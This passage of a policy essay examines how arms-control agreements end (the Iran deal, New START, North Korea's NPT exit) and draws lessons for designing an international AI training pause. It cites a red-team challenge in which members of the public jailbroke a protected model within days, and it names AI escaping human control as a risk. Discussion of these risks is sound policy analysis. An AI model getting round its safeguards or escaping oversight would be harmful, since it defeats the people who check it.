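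Some monitoring would last for 20 or 25 years, and Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. Supporters argued that Iran would have little reason to break out if it could have a large legal programme by waiting, and that inspectors would learn a great deal in the meantime. Critics replied that Iran could wait and then, without breaking any rule, build enough centrifuges to cut its breakout time to weeks. President Trump gave the end dates as one of his reasons for leaving the deal in May 2018.

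The critics were right about what the text allowed, but the American withdrawal ended the limits much sooner than the text would have. Iran began to exceed them in the summer of 2019, when the centrifuge cap still had more than six years to run. Fearon's argument about shifting power explains why an end date can lead to an early withdrawal. A government can infer from the date roughly when its rival will be stronger, which gives it a reason to act before then. Trump also objected to Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, so the dates were probably only part of his motive.

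The end dates on the penalties caused trouble too. The United States attempted snapback in August 2020, two months before the arms embargo was due to end. The Europeans gave notice less than two months before their own right to use snapback expired, when they had to use it or lose it. Snapback would have expired five years before the uranium caps it was supposed to protect. If it had lasted as long as the caps, the Europeans could have kept negotiating without giving up the threat.

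### New START runs out

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, and permitted one five-year extension (Arms Control Association, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*), which the two governments used in 2021. The extension ran until 5 February 2026, after which only a new treaty or an informal promise could preserve the limits. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of not complying.

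In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. *Putin's Nuclear Offer*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, recommended accepting if Russia agreed to follow-on negotiations and at least a partial return to the treaty's terms. Trump at first called the offer a good idea, but by January he was telling The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). On the day the treaty ended, he rejected an extension and called for a "new, improved and modernized" treaty, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026).

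The limits ended because the two governments did not agree to keep them, whereas under snapback a failure to agree brought the sanctions back. Negotiators who set an end date also decide what happens if the parties do nothing, and this can matter more than the date.

The United States and Russia could deploy more warheads fairly quickly by uploading, which means putting stored warheads back on missiles. New START counted only deployed warheads, so both countries could legally keep others in storage as a hedge, and the treaty's end date made that hedge more valuable. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, pointed out this reserve the day after the treaty ended. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could sprint ahead if the Americans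 started uploading. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did.

By July, according to an interview with Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, the United States had not announced any increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to use its reserve and to refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). In October, *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argued that the US administration would be right to upload warheads. Ten months after the treaty ended, neither government seems to have announced that it has passed the old limits. That is only modest evidence of restraint, because without inspections each has to rely on its own intelligence, and satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Both arsenals are also so large that a few hundred more warheads would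 probably change little, whereas a developer released from an AI pause might gain much more from moving first.

Talks on a replacement have been slow to start. US and Russian representatives reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in February. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) notes that they set no timetable, and *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) finds no steps towards limits in their joint statement.

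China is a large part of the difficulty. Trump wants China in the next treaty, but it has little reason to accept limits, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have over 5,000 (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)). DiNanno called China's expansion "breakout growth", although no agreement limits the size of its arsenal. American opponents of New START long argued that a treaty with Russia alone kept the United States from deterring both rivals. An AI pause would face the same complaint if a serious developer stayed outside it.

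### North Korea's disputed exit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea is the only member that has used this right, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons. (Finke gives the notice period as six months, but the treaty's text says three.)

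North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many other members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. The negotiators could have prevented this dispute by stating in the treaty that a suspended notice lapses.

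A full notice period would have lasted until April, but it would probably have made little difference, because the other governments already had months of warning and had not agreed on a response.

Such clauses also let the departing state judge its own reasons for leaving. In 2002 the United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states, which its drafters had not had in mind. No court or council had to agree that the circumstances were extraordinary.

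### What eight treaties leave out

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, wanted to know how an AI agreement should end. His paper examines eight treaties or pairs of treaties:

- four on nuclear arms and missile defence, namely the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (with its successors), the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons;
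- the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention;
- the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

None of them states criteria for ending the treaty. They mostly regulate how a single member may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The lack of such criteria matters little for biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. But most proposals for an AI pause treat it as temporary, and there are few precedents for deciding when to end it.

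Finke assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing used to train a model. He also assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, so each would comply mainly to protect its reputation. AI would still improve under the cap through better data and methods. The parties would raise the cap in steps as they met relaxation conditions, and a high enough cap would amount to ending the agreement.

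He judges possible conditions by four tests, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition should track whether AI development has really become safe, even when companies with money at stake try to meet it on paper.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: governments should keep a plausible way out, since their view of AI may change quickly.
3. Verifiability: everyone should be able to see whether the parties have met the condition.
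4. Precedent: governments will trust a device more if it has worked before.

The order depends on how worried the governments are. Finke assumes that they expect large economic gains from AI and also fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Under those assumptions, accuracy comes first because a mistake in either direction would have serious consequences.

| Way of ending the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
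|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| An end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

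These grades are one researcher's judgement, and the precedent for having no condition gets a low grade in the paper's text but a medium one in its table. Still, the table clearly shows the main problem, that the conditions easiest to check provide little evidence of safety.

Preparedness, the only condition that scores high on accuracy, covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. An expert council could estimate the risk of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the limits. But governments might disagree with the council about which risks count, or want to be more or less cautious. Finke also considers narrower milestones, such as mathematical proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, a full account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers, or a test in which well-paid attackers fail to make a capable model produce harmful material.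 In one example he cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none defeated it on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days, so a condition based on the first result would have loosened the limits too early.

Parties could manipulate some of the other conditions. If the limits stayed in place until AI stopped causing serious incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. A period without incidents would also be weak evidence that lifting the limits was safe, because it would show only that models below the cap were safe. If the condition were a joint global project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

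### Five years, then conditions

Finke proposes limiting training immediately but postponing the hardest decision, which is the conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties would cap training for five years and set up a new organisation to propose those conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

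Finke takes the ozone treaties as a model. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research without binding cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added the cuts two years later. Finke reverses the order and puts binding limits first, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion. Five years under the cap would also show how it affects safety research.

A party could leave earlier if extraordinary events justified it, with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building the data centre. The notice period should let members leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a data centre using about a gigawatt of power would take 12 months, but the fastest build-out of a frontier data centre so far took around four, and Finke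 uses the shorter figure. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent had a notice period shorter than four months.

The calculation protects a departing member from an outsider. It protects the remaining members less, because the departing member may already have built data centres and could start a large training run on the day its notice ends. The remaining members would have four months to prepare, which may be enough if they also have chips ready, but every government would then want to keep chips ready throughout the pause. Finke would drop the right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty did relatively well without an early exit. Its members could not end it for about 14 years, and they had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, and the treaty ended two years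 later, on the earliest date the text allowed.

### An agreement without an end date

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several signs of this. Researchers would have been solving alignment problems for years and would agree on which methods work, governments would have strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project would be developing AI with caution. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these is a formal condition in the treaty text, so the parties would still have to decide when they had met them.

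Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. All parties to the treaty would meet for a review every three years. Amending the treaty would require consensus in its executive council, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely. The drafters regard this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits.

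A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Afterwards it could still face sabotage or military attack if it worked towards superintelligence. These terms would keep a government from using withdrawal as a legal route to a breakout. But a government that wants advanced AI would gain almost nothing by leaving legally, so it might prefer to cheat or leave without notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger barriers, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but do not include them in the draft.

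### Who can block what

A fixed end date encourages developers to stockpile. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse will use its last months to prepare, and that companies will concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. Developers could start preparing much earlier. In Gan's scenario, computing capacity doubles every six months during a pause, and the main example stops holding after about 19 months. If the doubling somehow continued through the five years of Finke's halt, developers would have about a thousand times as much computing capacity at the end. A cap on training runs alone would not prevent this.

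An open-ended pause reduces the value of preparing for a particular end date, but it is harder for governments to join. Each has to trust that its rivals will one day agree to lift the limits, even if those rivals benefit from keeping them. The United States might resist lifting a freeze that preserved its lead, and China might resist lifting one just as American developers were ready to restart.

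Finke's design and the draft treaty both contain a veto. Under Finke's design, a party that wants to race again can end the agreement by refusing every proposed condition and every extension. In the draft treaty, the limits stay if the United States or China refuses every amendment. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties approve the conditions, which would weaken the veto, but the other parties would have to accept being outvoted on their own security.

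Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparing for a restart costs a developer 3 units and earns it 10 if the limits end. Preparing is then profitable on average whenever the chance of an end is above 30 per cent. Three governments decide independently, and each has an 85 per cent chance of wanting to continue. If the agreement ends unless all three renew it, the chance that it ends is about 39 per cent, so developers prepare. If it continues unless all three agree to end it, the chance is about 0.3 per cent, and preparing is not worth the money. The second rule removes the incentive to prepare, but it could keep the limits in force long after two of the three governments had good reason to think them unnecessary.

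Whether it is worse for limits to end too early or last too long depends mainly on how dangerous AI still is when the end date arrives. People who expect alignment to take decades will want limits that continue by default, while those who think it may take a few years, or who fear that a rival would abuse a permanent veto, have good reason to want an end date. A compromise would be to raise the cap in small steps after the fixed period and end the limits on chip numbers last, so that no single date would be worth stockpiling for.

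### A short halt during talks

Talks on an AI pause might begin with a halt of a few months, which the parties could renew while they negotiated. Such a halt could do without conditions for relaxing it, a new organisation to set those conditions, or strict rules on research, because little would change in a few months. But it would need some things that matter less in a long treaty.

A pause in AI development, especially a short one, should start as soon as the parties announce it, to leave developers less time to rush. The nuclear powers rushed to test before the talks of 1958, and Iran hurried to convert uranium before the suspension of November 2004. A burst of training before a ten-year treaty would be small compared with what the treaty achieved, but before a three-month halt it could outweigh everything the halt achieved.

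A pause should end on a set date, regardless of the state of the talks. North Korea promised in 2012 to stop enrichment at Yongbyon only while productive talks continued, which left it free to decide whether they were productive. All parties should also commit to the same text. In 1959 the United States promised only to announce a resumption of nuclear testing, while the Soviet Union promised not to resume first, and each could later accuse the other of bad faith.

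A short halt also needs a rule for renewal. The halt could continue automatically for another three months unless a party objected in writing some weeks before the end date, which would give the others notice that training might resume. To discourage objections, the parties could tie each renewal to a benefit such as the next shipment of chips, as the six powers released Iran's money in instalments.

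The greatest danger may be that the parties keep renewing a short halt without strengthening its checks. Eisenhower offered to halt nuclear testing for one year, and the halt lasted almost three years without inspectors. If an AI halt were extended in the same way, developers would keep adding chips during a long pause that had only the checks meant for a short one. Each renewal should therefore require something more, such as a verified count of the chips at the next group of data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations article likewise recommended getting something in return for another year of New START's limits.
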